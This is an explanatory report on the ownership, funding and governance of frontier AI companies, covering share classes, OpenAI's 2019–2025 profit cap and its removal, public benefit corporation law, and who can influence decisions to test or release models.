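# How Frontier AI Companies Are Structured, and Whether Investors Influence Their Safety Decisions

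## How a frontier AI company is owned, funded and governed

A frontier AI company, or lab, develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Prominent examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All five are businesses or parts of businesses in which outside investors own large stakes. Several also say they have a purpose beyond profit, and OpenAI and Anthropic have written theirs into their legal structure. A nonprofit chooses the directors of OpenAI's commercial company, and a trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors. Whether an investor can affect how such a company tests, restricts or delays a model depends partly on ordinary company law, which sets the rules for ownership, voting and dismissal.

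### Stockholders, directors and officers

A corporation issues shares of stock, and anyone who owns a share is a stockholder. In a conventional corporation, stockholders elect a board of directors, usually every year. The board oversees the business and appoints the officers, such as the chief executive, who run it from day to day and hire everyone else. The board can also fire the chief executive. Stockholders can vote directors out, but they cannot fire the chief executive themselves or vote on whether to launch a product. If they dislike a decision, they can try to persuade or replace the board, or sell their shares.

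One person can hold several of these positions. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, a board member and a large stockholder. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of the company's seven co-founders, including Amodei, owns about 240 million shares.

The charter is the document that creates a corporation. In Delaware, whose law governs both Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company, it is formally called the certificate of incorporation. It sets out the kinds of shares, the rights attached to each, and any special rule about who picks the directors. Amending it normally takes a board proposal and then a stockholder vote, so a right in the charter is harder to undo than a company policy, which management can often rewrite by itself.

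Directors and officers also owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act for someone else's benefit. They must inform themselves properly before making decisions (the duty of care) and put the company's interests ahead of their own (the duty of loyalty). A corporate director owes loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders as a whole, so a director nominated by a venture fund or picked by a trust or nonprofit cannot simply follow that organization's instructions.

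In a conventional company, these duties roughly amount to pursuing the stockholders' long-run financial return, though courts give directors a lot of room to judge how best to do so. A public benefit corporation (PBC), the legal form of both Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company, is a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh the interests of people it affects and a public purpose in its charter. A nonprofit has no stockholders. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public it exists to benefit. Most of them also sit on the commercial company's board, where they have separate duties. OpenAI agreed to give these directors annual training on their duties on each board.

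### Three powers that a share normally joins

An ordinary share gives its owner three things:

- economic rights, meaning a claim on the profits the company pays out and on the price if someone buys the company;
- a vote on general matters, such as a merger or a change to the charter;
- a vote in the election of directors.

If a company has only one kind of share, a holder of 30% of the stock has 30% of each of the three. That holder collects 30% of every dividend but may be unable to elect any directors, because under the usual voting rules a holder of 51% can fill every seat on the board.

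A charter can separate the three powers by creating more than one share class, each with its own voting and economic rights. Alder, an invented company, has five directors and 70 voting shares. The founder owns 40 of those shares, and employees and small investors own the other 30. A chip supplier invested money in exchange for 30 shares with the same economic rights but no vote. A charity owns one special share, which lets it elect all five directors but gives it no vote on general matters and no claim on Alder's money. Suppose a buyer offers $200 million for the whole company.

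| Holder | Receives from the sale | Share of general votes | Directors chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founder (40 voting shares) | $80 million | 57% | None |
| Employees and small investors (30 voting shares) | $60 million | 43% | None |
| Chip supplier (30 non-voting shares) | $60 million | None | None |
| Charity (1 special share) | Nothing | None | All five |

The sale is a merger, which normally needs the approval of both the board and the stockholders. The charity picks the entire board, so its directors could stop the sale, although the charity would receive nothing from it. The founder cannot elect any directors but wins any general vote that needs a simple majority, and so could also stop the sale. The supplier has 30% of the economic rights but no say in whether the sale goes ahead.

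When a company issues new shares to raise money, existing holders' percentages shrink, which is called dilution. If Alder sells 100 new voting shares to investors, the founder's share of the vote falls from about 57% (40 of 70 votes) to 24% (40 of 170), and the founder loses the majority. The supplier's share of the proceeds if the company is sold falls from 30% to 15%. The charity still picks five directors, because its right to do so doesn't depend on a percentage of shares. If Alder sold non-voting shares instead, the founder would keep 57% of the vote, so a founder who expects to raise money repeatedly has a reason to set up share classes early.

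Such arrangements are also common outside AI. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

Anthropic separates voting power from economic rights to an unusual degree. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock. The public buys Class A, which has one vote per share. Class N has the same economic rights but votes only where the law requires it. A company owned by the co-founders holds the single Class F share, which has 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no economic rights. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, holds the Class T stock, which elects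 a majority of the board and has no economic rights. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E, which votes only on a few limited matters and has no economic rights.

OpenAI comes close to the invented case in a different way. When it finished reorganising its commercial arm as OpenAI Group PBC in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27% of that company, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held 26%. The Foundation appoints every director, even though Microsoft's stake is slightly larger.

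The letters used for share classes have no fixed meaning across companies. Anthropic's Class N stock has no votes, while OpenAI's Class N stock is held by the Foundation and gives it the sole right to appoint directors.

An investor's rights depend on more than its share class. Delaware law gives even holders of non-voting stock a vote on some charter changes that would harm their class in particular. Investors can also negotiate further rights by contract, such as access to information, a non-voting observer seat at board meetings, or a veto over certain transactions.

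### Why these companies need outside capital

Building a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run AI models. A developer has to secure most of it before the model earns anything, pay for more each time a customer uses the model, and meanwhile start on a more expensive successor. Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) gives these rising costs as the reason AI companies must keep raising funds. Large revenues have not removed the need. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion, according to a company filing that Lévesque cites. Google and Meta can draw on advertising profits, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable source of profit, so they sell shares, borrow, or do both. In June 2026 OpenAI took its first step towards an initial public offering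 (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). Anthropic completed its IPO in November. Together with a private sale of stock on the same terms, it raised about $119.5 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026), of which roughly $2 billion went to existing stockholders selling their shares rather than to the company.

In the private sale, Anthropic sold about $26 billion of its non-voting Class N stock to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Its prospectus describes the holders of this class as "primarily strategic business partners". A strategic investor also does business with the company, for example by selling it cloud computing. It can therefore profit from the company's purchases as well as from its shares, and the company may depend on it for supplies whether or not those shares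 have votes. Google also competes with Anthropic through Google DeepMind.

### Safety frameworks and the decision to release

A safety commitment is a company's public promise to test, restrict, delay or stop a model under stated conditions. A company's safety framework is the document that contains these commitments. It typically lists dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them, and ties each threshold to precautions the company must have in place.

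The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. OpenAI first placed a model at the Critical level in September 2026, in *Path to Astra*. It judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

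Companies now write some of these documents with regulators in mind. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that follows the company, dates the framework to May 2026. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that reduce the risk enough.

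At OpenAI, an officer judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards, and can recommend release, ask for more evaluation, or advise stronger protections. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without waiting for the group's advice.

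The board sits above the chief executive and, under the framework, can reverse a release decision or order a different course. Under the memorandum with California, the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board, can also require changes, including halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) found it unclear from Anthropic's prospectus who has the final say over releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule giving the decision to the board. Without such a rule, companies generally leave product launches to management unless the directors choose to take them up.

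A stockholder who wants to change a release decision by formal means therefore has to work through the board, so it matters who elects the board.

### Who elects the board

For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the board in question is that of the parent or listed company. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent, and xAI belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. At OpenAI, only the Foundation appoints directors. It can also remove them and, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), so can a two-thirds vote of stockholders, though stockholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

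| Company | Board | Who elects it, December 2026 | Economic rights of those electors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group PBC | The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director | 26% stake as of October 2025 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, PBC | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; the co-founders' Class F share decides the other three | None from either class; the co-founders also own Class A stock |
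| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Alphabet's stockholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes | Yes, through the same shares |
| Meta | Meta Platforms | Meta's stockholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes | Yes, through the same shares |
| xAI | SpaceX | SpaceX's stockholders; Elon Musk holds a majority of the votes | Yes, through the same shares |

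## OpenAI's profit cap, 2019 to 2025

From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI limited each investor's total return. Anything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI had started in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shares to sell, and it raised about $137 million in cash donations. OpenAI (2024) later wrote that by 2019 its leaders thought they would need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI, the company means AI that can work largely on its own and do most jobs of economic value better than people can.

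On 11 March 2019, OpenAI announced a limited partnership named OpenAI LP (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees became limited partners, who share in the profits, and the nonprofit became the general partner, which runs the business. Each limited partner negotiated a cap on their returns in advance. For first-round investors, the cap was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to agree lower multiples in later rounds as it made progress. OpenAI later raised money through a limited liability company, OpenAI Global, but kept the caps.

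### The arithmetic of a 100-times cap

An investor who put in $10 million under a 100-times cap could get back at most $1 billion, an example TechCrunch used when OpenAI announced the partnership. According to Sacra, an investment research firm, the first backers bought in when OpenAI's valuation was $1 billion. At that price, $10 million buys 1% of the company, and that stake reaches the cap once the company is worth $100 billion. If the company is worth $300 billion, an ordinary 1% stake brings in $3 billion, but the capped investor still receives $1 billion and the nonprofit gets the other $2 billion.

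Dilution raises the valuation at which the investor reaches the cap. If later share sales shrink the stake from 1% to 0.5%, the company has to be worth $200 billion instead of $100 billion. The cap also applied only to money that OpenAI paid out. A valuation reflects a guess about future profits, so passing $100 billion did not by itself send any money to the nonprofit.

OpenAI's valuation rose to $157 billion in October 2024, $300 billion in March 2025, and later $500 billion in a sale of existing shares, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Reaching the profit cap had seemed a remote possibility in 2019, but it was a realistic prospect for the earliest backers by the time OpenAI abolished the cap.

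### Incentives below and above the cap

OpenAI hoped that capping returns would make investors and employees readier to accept decisions that favoured safety over profit. An investor who has reached the cap gains nothing from further profit, but one far below it gains from every rise in the company's value, as an ordinary stockholder does. First-round investors in 2019 were nowhere near their 100-fold cap, so they had almost the same financial motives as any other startup investor. The cap also had no time limit, so investors still did better by reaching it sooner.

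Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who sued the company over its move away from nonprofit status, testified in 2026 that with a "super high" cap OpenAI is "really a for-profit at that point" (Ortutay, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*, 2026). The jury sided with OpenAI in May, after OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had sued too late (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, 2026).

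A lower cap has a stronger effect, though it may not help safety. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, imagines a startup worth $100 million in which a capped investor owns half. Its managers propose a safety feature with an even chance of raising the company's value to $120 million, perhaps by preventing lawsuits, or lowering it to $90 million because of the feature's cost. On average the feature adds $5 million, so an uncapped owner of the other half expects to gain $2.5 million and supports it. Whether the capped investor supports it depends on the size of the cap.

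| Cap on the investor's payout | Payout if the company is worth $90 million | Payout if it is worth $120 million | Expected gain or loss from the feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | None |
| $50 million | $45 million | $50 million | Loss of $2.5 million |
| $500 million | $45 million | $60 million | Gain of $2.5 million |

With the $50 million cap, the investor bears half of any loss and gets none of the gain, and so has a financial reason to oppose a feature that is good for both the company and the public. The investor would have the same reason to oppose a rushed product launch with the same odds. A cap close to an investor's expected return therefore discourages financial gambles in general, including some safety measures.

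Weiss also points out that a cap limits only what investors earn from their stake, not what a strategic investor gains from selling computing to the startup or from early access to its technology. Such motives are common. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture funds, the investment arms of large companies, in which only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic goals.

### What the cap left to other rules

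The cap determined how profits were divided and put no requirements on how OpenAI tested its models or when it released them. Other parts of the 2019 arrangement dealt with conduct. Investors and employees signed agreements that the partnership's duty to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of the company's principles, came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts.

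OpenAI could have released a dangerous model without breaking any investor's cap, and if the model had been profitable enough, the nonprofit would have collected the excess. A company can also have safeguards without limiting investors' returns. When OpenAI dropped the caps in October 2025, it kept nonprofit control, which affects who the directors are, and adopted a public benefit purpose, which affects what they must consider.

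### Later caps and the reported yearly rise

The cap of 100 times the amount invested applied only to the first round. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, and Fortune (2019) reported OpenAI's statement that this investment was not part of the first round. Weiss cites a press rumour that Microsoft's cap was 20 times. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", apparently for new investments. OpenAI has never published a full list of its caps.

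In November 2023 *The Economist* reported that a rule change would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025 (*Non-profit motives*). The forum post attributes the same claim to *The Information*, a technology news site, and adds that OpenAI had neither discussed nor acknowledged the change. Without a published contract or confirmation from OpenAI, the evidence for the yearly increase is limited to press reports.

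The reported 20% annual increases in the cap would have been a large concession. If they compounded, a 100-times cap would become about 207 times after four years and 619 times after ten. An investment growing by less than 20% a year would never reach its cap, so the nonprofit would never receive any excess from it. But OpenAI abolished the caps in the first year of the reported increases, so the increases can have had little effect.

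### Funding that depended on restructuring

By August 2024 OpenAI was discussing a change to the profit cap with investors. Wccftech's *OpenAI Considering Removing Cap On Profits For Investors* relays a *Financial Times* report in which one source described talk of making OpenAI "a more traditional investment". In October the company raised $6.6 billion from a group led by the venture firm Thrive Capital. Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reported that investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not complete its shift to a for-profit structure within two years. According to a Reuters report that Weiss quotes, the condition also included removing the profit cap.

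Accounts of the penalty differ. ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain* reports that some investors could renegotiate or withdraw their money, while The Peak, citing documents that *The New York Times* saw, reports that the investment would turn into debt. These may be partial descriptions of the same contract. The investors bought convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares when a specified event happens. NE Herald's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI secures $6.6 billion funding with investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* identifies that event as the for-profit conversion and the lifting of the cap.

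In the next round, on 31 March 2025, the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, $10 billion of which it planned to pass on to other investors. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), the size of the second payment depended on OpenAI completing "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025, or early 2026 in certain circumstances. A waterfall is the set of rules for who gets paid, in what order and how much, so OpenAI's included the profit caps.

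| SoftBank's planned payments | If OpenAI restructured in time | If it did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First, April 2025 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Second, December 2025 | Up to $30 billion | $10 billion |
| Total | Up to $40 billion | $20 billion |

Missing the deadline would have cost OpenAI up to $20 billion in new investment. According to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, investors in the two rounds could reportedly claw back $26.6 billion, but SoftBank's published terms describe a smaller second payment and mention no refund.

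OpenAI also had to persuade existing investors to exchange their capped claims for stock. These claims differed between investors (Levine, 2025, *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*). Microsoft was the biggest holdout, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Get 27% of OpenAI, Access to AI Models Until 2032*. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, about two months before SoftBank's main deadline. SoftBank made its final payment of $22.5 billion on 26 December, and money from other investors brought the round to $41 billion (TechInformed).

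This is strong evidence that investors helped change OpenAI's structure. SoftBank stated in a public document how much of its investment depended on the change, and OpenAI wrote in December 2024 that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" at the scale of funding it wanted. It is less clear who first proposed the condition. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, OpenAI told investors in the $6.6 billion round that it would restructure. Management may have wanted the change anyway, particularly as the caps also applied to employees. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Harvard law professor Jesse Fried said that OpenAI's original choice to be a nonprofit constrained how its structure could evolve when it needed funds.

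The investors' terms did not determine every part of the restructuring. OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have ended both nonprofit control and the caps. In May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the company decided to keep the nonprofit in charge, and SoftBank still paid in full. Lévesque argues that the leading AI companies end up resolving any tension between mission and money in favour of financial interest. That describes the end of the cap well, but fits less well with the survival of nonprofit control.

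None of the published or reported conditions concerned model testing, safeguards or release dates. Without a cap, investors and employees have more to gain from very large profits, which could make them less patient with delays. Showing that investors changed OpenAI's safety decisions would require evidence about a particular decision.

### The case for and against abolishing the cap

OpenAI's main argument was that it needed far more money than it had expected. The 2019 estimate was $10 billion, but in May 2025 Altman wrote that serving everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually take trillions. Altman also said that better access to capital would make it easier to buy other companies (Fortune (2025)). In a letter that OpenAI (2025) published, Altman wrote that the cap had suited a world with "one dominant AGI effort" and made less sense with many strong competitors.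 The nonprofit gives up less by surrendering its claim to enormous profits if no single company is likely to capture them.

Obsolete replies that a cap nobody expects to reach shouldn't bother investors, so their reported push to remove it suggests they thought OpenAI might well exceed it. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't require investors to have expected trillions in profit. Suppose an investor bought in at the October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, with an illustrative cap of five times their investment. Ignoring dilution, they would reach the cap when OpenAI was worth $785 billion. According to Briefs, OpenAI raised money at an $852 billion valuation in 2026. Later investors with low caps had good reason to object, even if they expected much less than the founders had once hoped for. The same reasoning implies that the nonprofit's claim on profits above the caps had value.

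OpenAI also argued that the nonprofit would have money to spend sooner. Under the caps, the nonprofit might have waited many years for any excess profit. In the restructuring it received stock worth about $130 billion, which OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor (2025), called "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" in *Built to benefit everyone*.

It is hard to judge whether this exchange was fair. The nonprofit previously had a stake of about 2%, according to a 2023 report that Not For Private Gain cites, plus the right to all profits above the caps. It now has a 26% stake and a warrant that gives it an undisclosed number of extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The attorneys general hired their own financial advisers to check that the deal was fair to the nonprofit (80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*). Not For Private Gain argues that outsiders cannot fully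 assess the deal without the details of the caps and the warrant.

Zvi's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* cites an estimate by Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine that the old caps reached only about $272 billion. As a rough comparison, suppose this means that investors and employees could together collect $272 billion before everything else went to the nonprofit. If OpenAI were eventually worth $300 billion, the nonprofit would have received $28 billion under the caps, against $78 billion from its current 26% stake. At $1 trillion, it would have received $728 billion under the caps, against $260 billion now. The nonprofit would receive the same amount under either arrangement if OpenAI were worth about $368 billion.

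These figures leave out the warrant, the old 2% stake, further dilution and the long wait for payment. If the reported 20% yearly increase applied to all the caps, it would raise the $272 billion to about $564 billion in four years. Even so, the exchange looks good for the nonprofit if OpenAI is moderately successful and bad if it is extremely successful, which is the case the cap was meant for. Zvi quotes Greg Brockman, another co-founder, predicting that if OpenAI succeeded, "all but a fraction is returned to the world".

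Not For Private Gain also argues that the replacement poses a safety risk. The warrant pays out only if the share price rises tenfold within 15 years, so it could lead the nonprofit, which can halt releases, to favour speed when caution would serve the public better. The old claim on above-cap profits also rewarded the nonprofit for enormous commercial success, but it had no deadline.

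## What a public benefit corporation must do, and who can enforce it

When OpenAI dropped its profit caps in October 2025, its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation (PBC), the form Anthropic already had. The Delaware General Assembly created the form in 2013, and its rules are in sections 361 to 368 of the state's General Corporation Law. A PBC otherwise follows the same law as any other Delaware corporation, including the rules for issuing shares and electing directors. It can pay dividends, and it gets no tax exemption for its public purpose.

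### Three interests to balance

Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit. This means a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on people or interests other than the stockholders as stockholders. The board must then run the company in a way that balances:

- the stockholders' financial interests;
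- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the public benefit named in the charter.

The statute doesn't rank or weight these interests, and the charters add little detail. Anthropic's stated public benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its 2021 charter referred instead to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to documents quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Neither version includes a test for when a model is too dangerous to release.

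Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation, by contrast, can consider employees, customers or the public only where doing so ultimately serves stockholders, as the Delaware judge Cook (2026) explained in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*

Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 shows how the duties of a PBC's board differ from those of an ordinary board. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis said that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duties, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. Gadinis slightly overstates the rule, since an ordinary board can refuse a bid if it believes stockholders will do better by waiting. But once it decides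 to sell control for cash, it must seek the best price reasonably available, and it can't take less to protect public debate. A PBC's board could have weighed the effect on Twitter's users against the price.

Boards of ordinary corporations have more freedom over product launches than over a sale of the company. They can delay a dangerous model on the grounds that an accident would bring lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. The PBC form matters when directors want to delay a model but can't honestly claim that the delay will pay for itself.

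### How the law protects directors

Under section 365(b), directors meet their duty to stockholders if they look at the relevant facts before making a balancing decision, have no personal interest that conflicts with it, and do not reach a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock is not by itself a conflict. Ervine, on the DealLawyers blog, relays one law firm's description of this as a "statutory business judgment rule". The business judgment rule is the courts' long-standing practice of not second-guessing honest business decisions.

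Directors also face little financial risk. A Delaware charter can free directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyal ones or those made in bad faith. Section 365(c) treats a failure to balance the required interests as neither disloyal nor in bad faith, unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. A stockholder who won such a case might therefore get a court order but no money from the directors.

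The Drakes Landing case shows how strong this protection is. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, urgently needed cash in January 2025 to meet the terms of its existing debt. Two of its lenders, Tilden Park and King Street, already owned 25.5% of its stock. They offered $20 million, later raised to about $28 million, together with the right to convert nearly $109 million of old debt into shares. The final conversion price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in MPower's 2021 funding round, and conversion would give the lenders about 85% of the company. Holders of more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal without a vote.

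Holders of nearly 30% of the stock sued, and Cook dismissed the case in July 2026 without a trial. Cook held that a PBC's directors do not have to get the highest price when they sell control, though courts might still examine such a sale more closely than other decisions. The stockholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested. According to Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026), they complained only about their own financial interests and did not challenge how the committee had balanced the other interests.

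The PBC form may not have decided the outcome. Law360 reports that Cook would "almost certainly" have also dismissed the claim under section 144, a separate protection that covers ordinary corporations too. The deal gave two investors the right to appoint seven directors between them, and MPower now needs their consent to issue stock, merge, or hire and fire managers. PBC law, which lets a board resist its investors, also allowed MPower's board to give them this control when the company ran short of cash.

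### The report to stockholders

A PBC must send its stockholders a statement at least once every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. Section 366 requires the statement to include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, factual results under those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done.

The board chooses the objectives and the standards. It doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless the company's charter or bylaws require that. An AI company could measure its success by the number of safety papers it publishes and leave out how often it released a model before testing was complete. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society.

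A specific objective would make the statement more useful. If a board promised outside testing before every major release and then skipped it, it would have to disclose the failure in its next statement, and stockholders could use that disclosure as evidence in a lawsuit.

### Who can sue

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2% of its shares or shares worth $2 million on the day the plaintiffs sue, whichever is less.

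Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 in its initial public offering. At that price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) gives the company's valuation as $1.5 trillion, so a 2% stake would be worth about $30 billion, or 15,000 times the $2 million. A hundred people who each held 241 shares, worth about $20,000, could bring a case together. If the share price doubled, they would need half as many shares.

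Non-voting shares also count toward the threshold, so the chip and cloud companies that hold Anthropic's non-voting stock appear able to sue too.

The 2% rule applies while a PBC is unlisted. OpenAI raised money in 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, which made 2% of the company worth about $17 billion. Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation each own far more than 2%, but an ordinary employee or small investor can't realistically reach the threshold.

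Stockholders who sue on the company's behalf (a derivative suit) must normally also have owned stock when the board made the decision. Campaigners can't wait for a dangerous release, buy $2 million of shares and then bring such a suit. The ownership threshold does not apply to other claims, such as claims that directors enriched themselves or misled investors.

The public has no right to sue under the PBC statute. Under Section 365(b), directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. Someone injured by a model has to rely on other law that applies to any company, such as negligence or product liability. Gioino reports that OpenAI faces several wrongful-death lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to self-harm and violence.

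### A delayed model and a risky release

Suppose two listed PBCs, Birch and Cedar, have the same public purpose as Anthropic. Each has a new model that it expects to earn $3 billion in six months, and each finds in testing that the model could help criminals break into computer systems. Birch's board delays its model for six months to build better safeguards. Cedar's board releases its model at once because it wants the revenue.

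| Who objects | To Birch's delay | To Cedar's release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stockholders with $2 million of stock | Can sue, claiming the board neglected their financial interests | Can sue, claiming the board neglected the public |
| Smaller stockholders | Can sue over the balance only by joining with others | Can sue over the balance only by joining with others |
| Members of the public | Cannot sue under the PBC statute | Cannot sue under the PBC statute, but may sue under other law if the model injures them |

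Birch's directors have a strong defense if they studied the test results, estimated the lost revenue and recorded why they chose to wait. Losing $3 billion doesn't make the decision irrational. An investor would have a better case if the board had never asked what the delay would cost, or if a director who voted for it also worked for a competitor that stood to gain.

Cedar's directors get the same protection. If they read the test results, considered the people at risk and decided that existing safeguards were good enough, a court would probably dismiss the case. The plaintiffs would have a better chance if the directors never saw the results, because the decision would then be uninformed. But at many companies the chief executive approves releases, and Cedar's board might never have made a decision. Plaintiffs would then probably have to show that the directors failed in their general duty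 to oversee the company, and Delaware courts rarely uphold such claims.

The two cases also differ in who has a reason to sue. Birch's delay costs every investor money, and a large fund may think a lawsuit is worth the expense. Cedar's release may raise the share price, so the plaintiffs would have to be stockholders who care enough about safety to challenge a decision that may have benefited them financially. Many more investors would want to sue if the release ended in disaster and the shares fell, but a lawsuit at that point would come too late to prevent the harm.

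Courts may also be too slow to affect either decision. The MPower stockholders sued on 6 August 2025 and asked for a fast hearing, but the court refused. Cook ruled almost a year later. On that timetable, Birch's six-month delay would be over and Cedar's model would have been in use for months before a judge even decided whether the case could go ahead.

### Permission or obligation to give up profit

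Lawyers agree that a PBC's board may put the public ahead of profit in a particular decision, but they describe the board's duty differently. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) says the PBC form "allows" Anthropic's board to pursue its mission alongside stockholders' interests. *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), by the law firm Wachtell Lipton, uses stronger language, saying directors "can and must balance" the three interests.

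The statute's wording supports Wachtell Lipton's view, since the board "shall" manage the company in a balanced way. A board that openly ignored the public would break the law. But the duty to weigh interests doesn't require a particular result. Directors could consider safety carefully before every release, choose profit each time, and still meet the standard in section 365(b), as long as each decision was one that a sensible person could approve.

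A PBC would have to give up profit only in an extreme case, where no reasonable person could think the money justified the danger. A release that reckless would probably also threaten the company's survival, so an ordinary corporation's board would have good reason to stop it. Drakes Landing doesn't settle how much further a PBC's duty goes, because the plaintiffs wanted a better deal for themselves, not more public benefit.

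A broad purpose weakens the duty further. Cedar's directors could argue that revenue pays for safety research, or that waiting would give the market to less careful competitors. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that competition, including from Chinese open-source models, might lead companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI to rethink their guardrails. A board that relaxed its safeguards for this reason could describe the decision as good for both humanity and stockholders, and a court would have little basis to disagree.

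The form therefore helps directors who want to be cautious more than it restrains those who don't. Directors of a PBC also can't truthfully say that their duty to investors forced them to release a model. Investors who want a faster release have to use other means, such as their votes, contracts or the threat to withhold money.

### Listed companies with this form

Few publicly traded companies are PBCs, and none of those closely resembles a frontier AI company. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that are listed or plan to be soon, including Warby Parker, which sells glasses, and Lemonade, an insurer. It also notes that court decisions on PBC directors' duties remain scarce. Veeva Systems, a software company, went public as an ordinary corporation in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021. Its stockholders had to approve the charter change, so public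 investors will sometimes accept the form even after buying into a conventional company.

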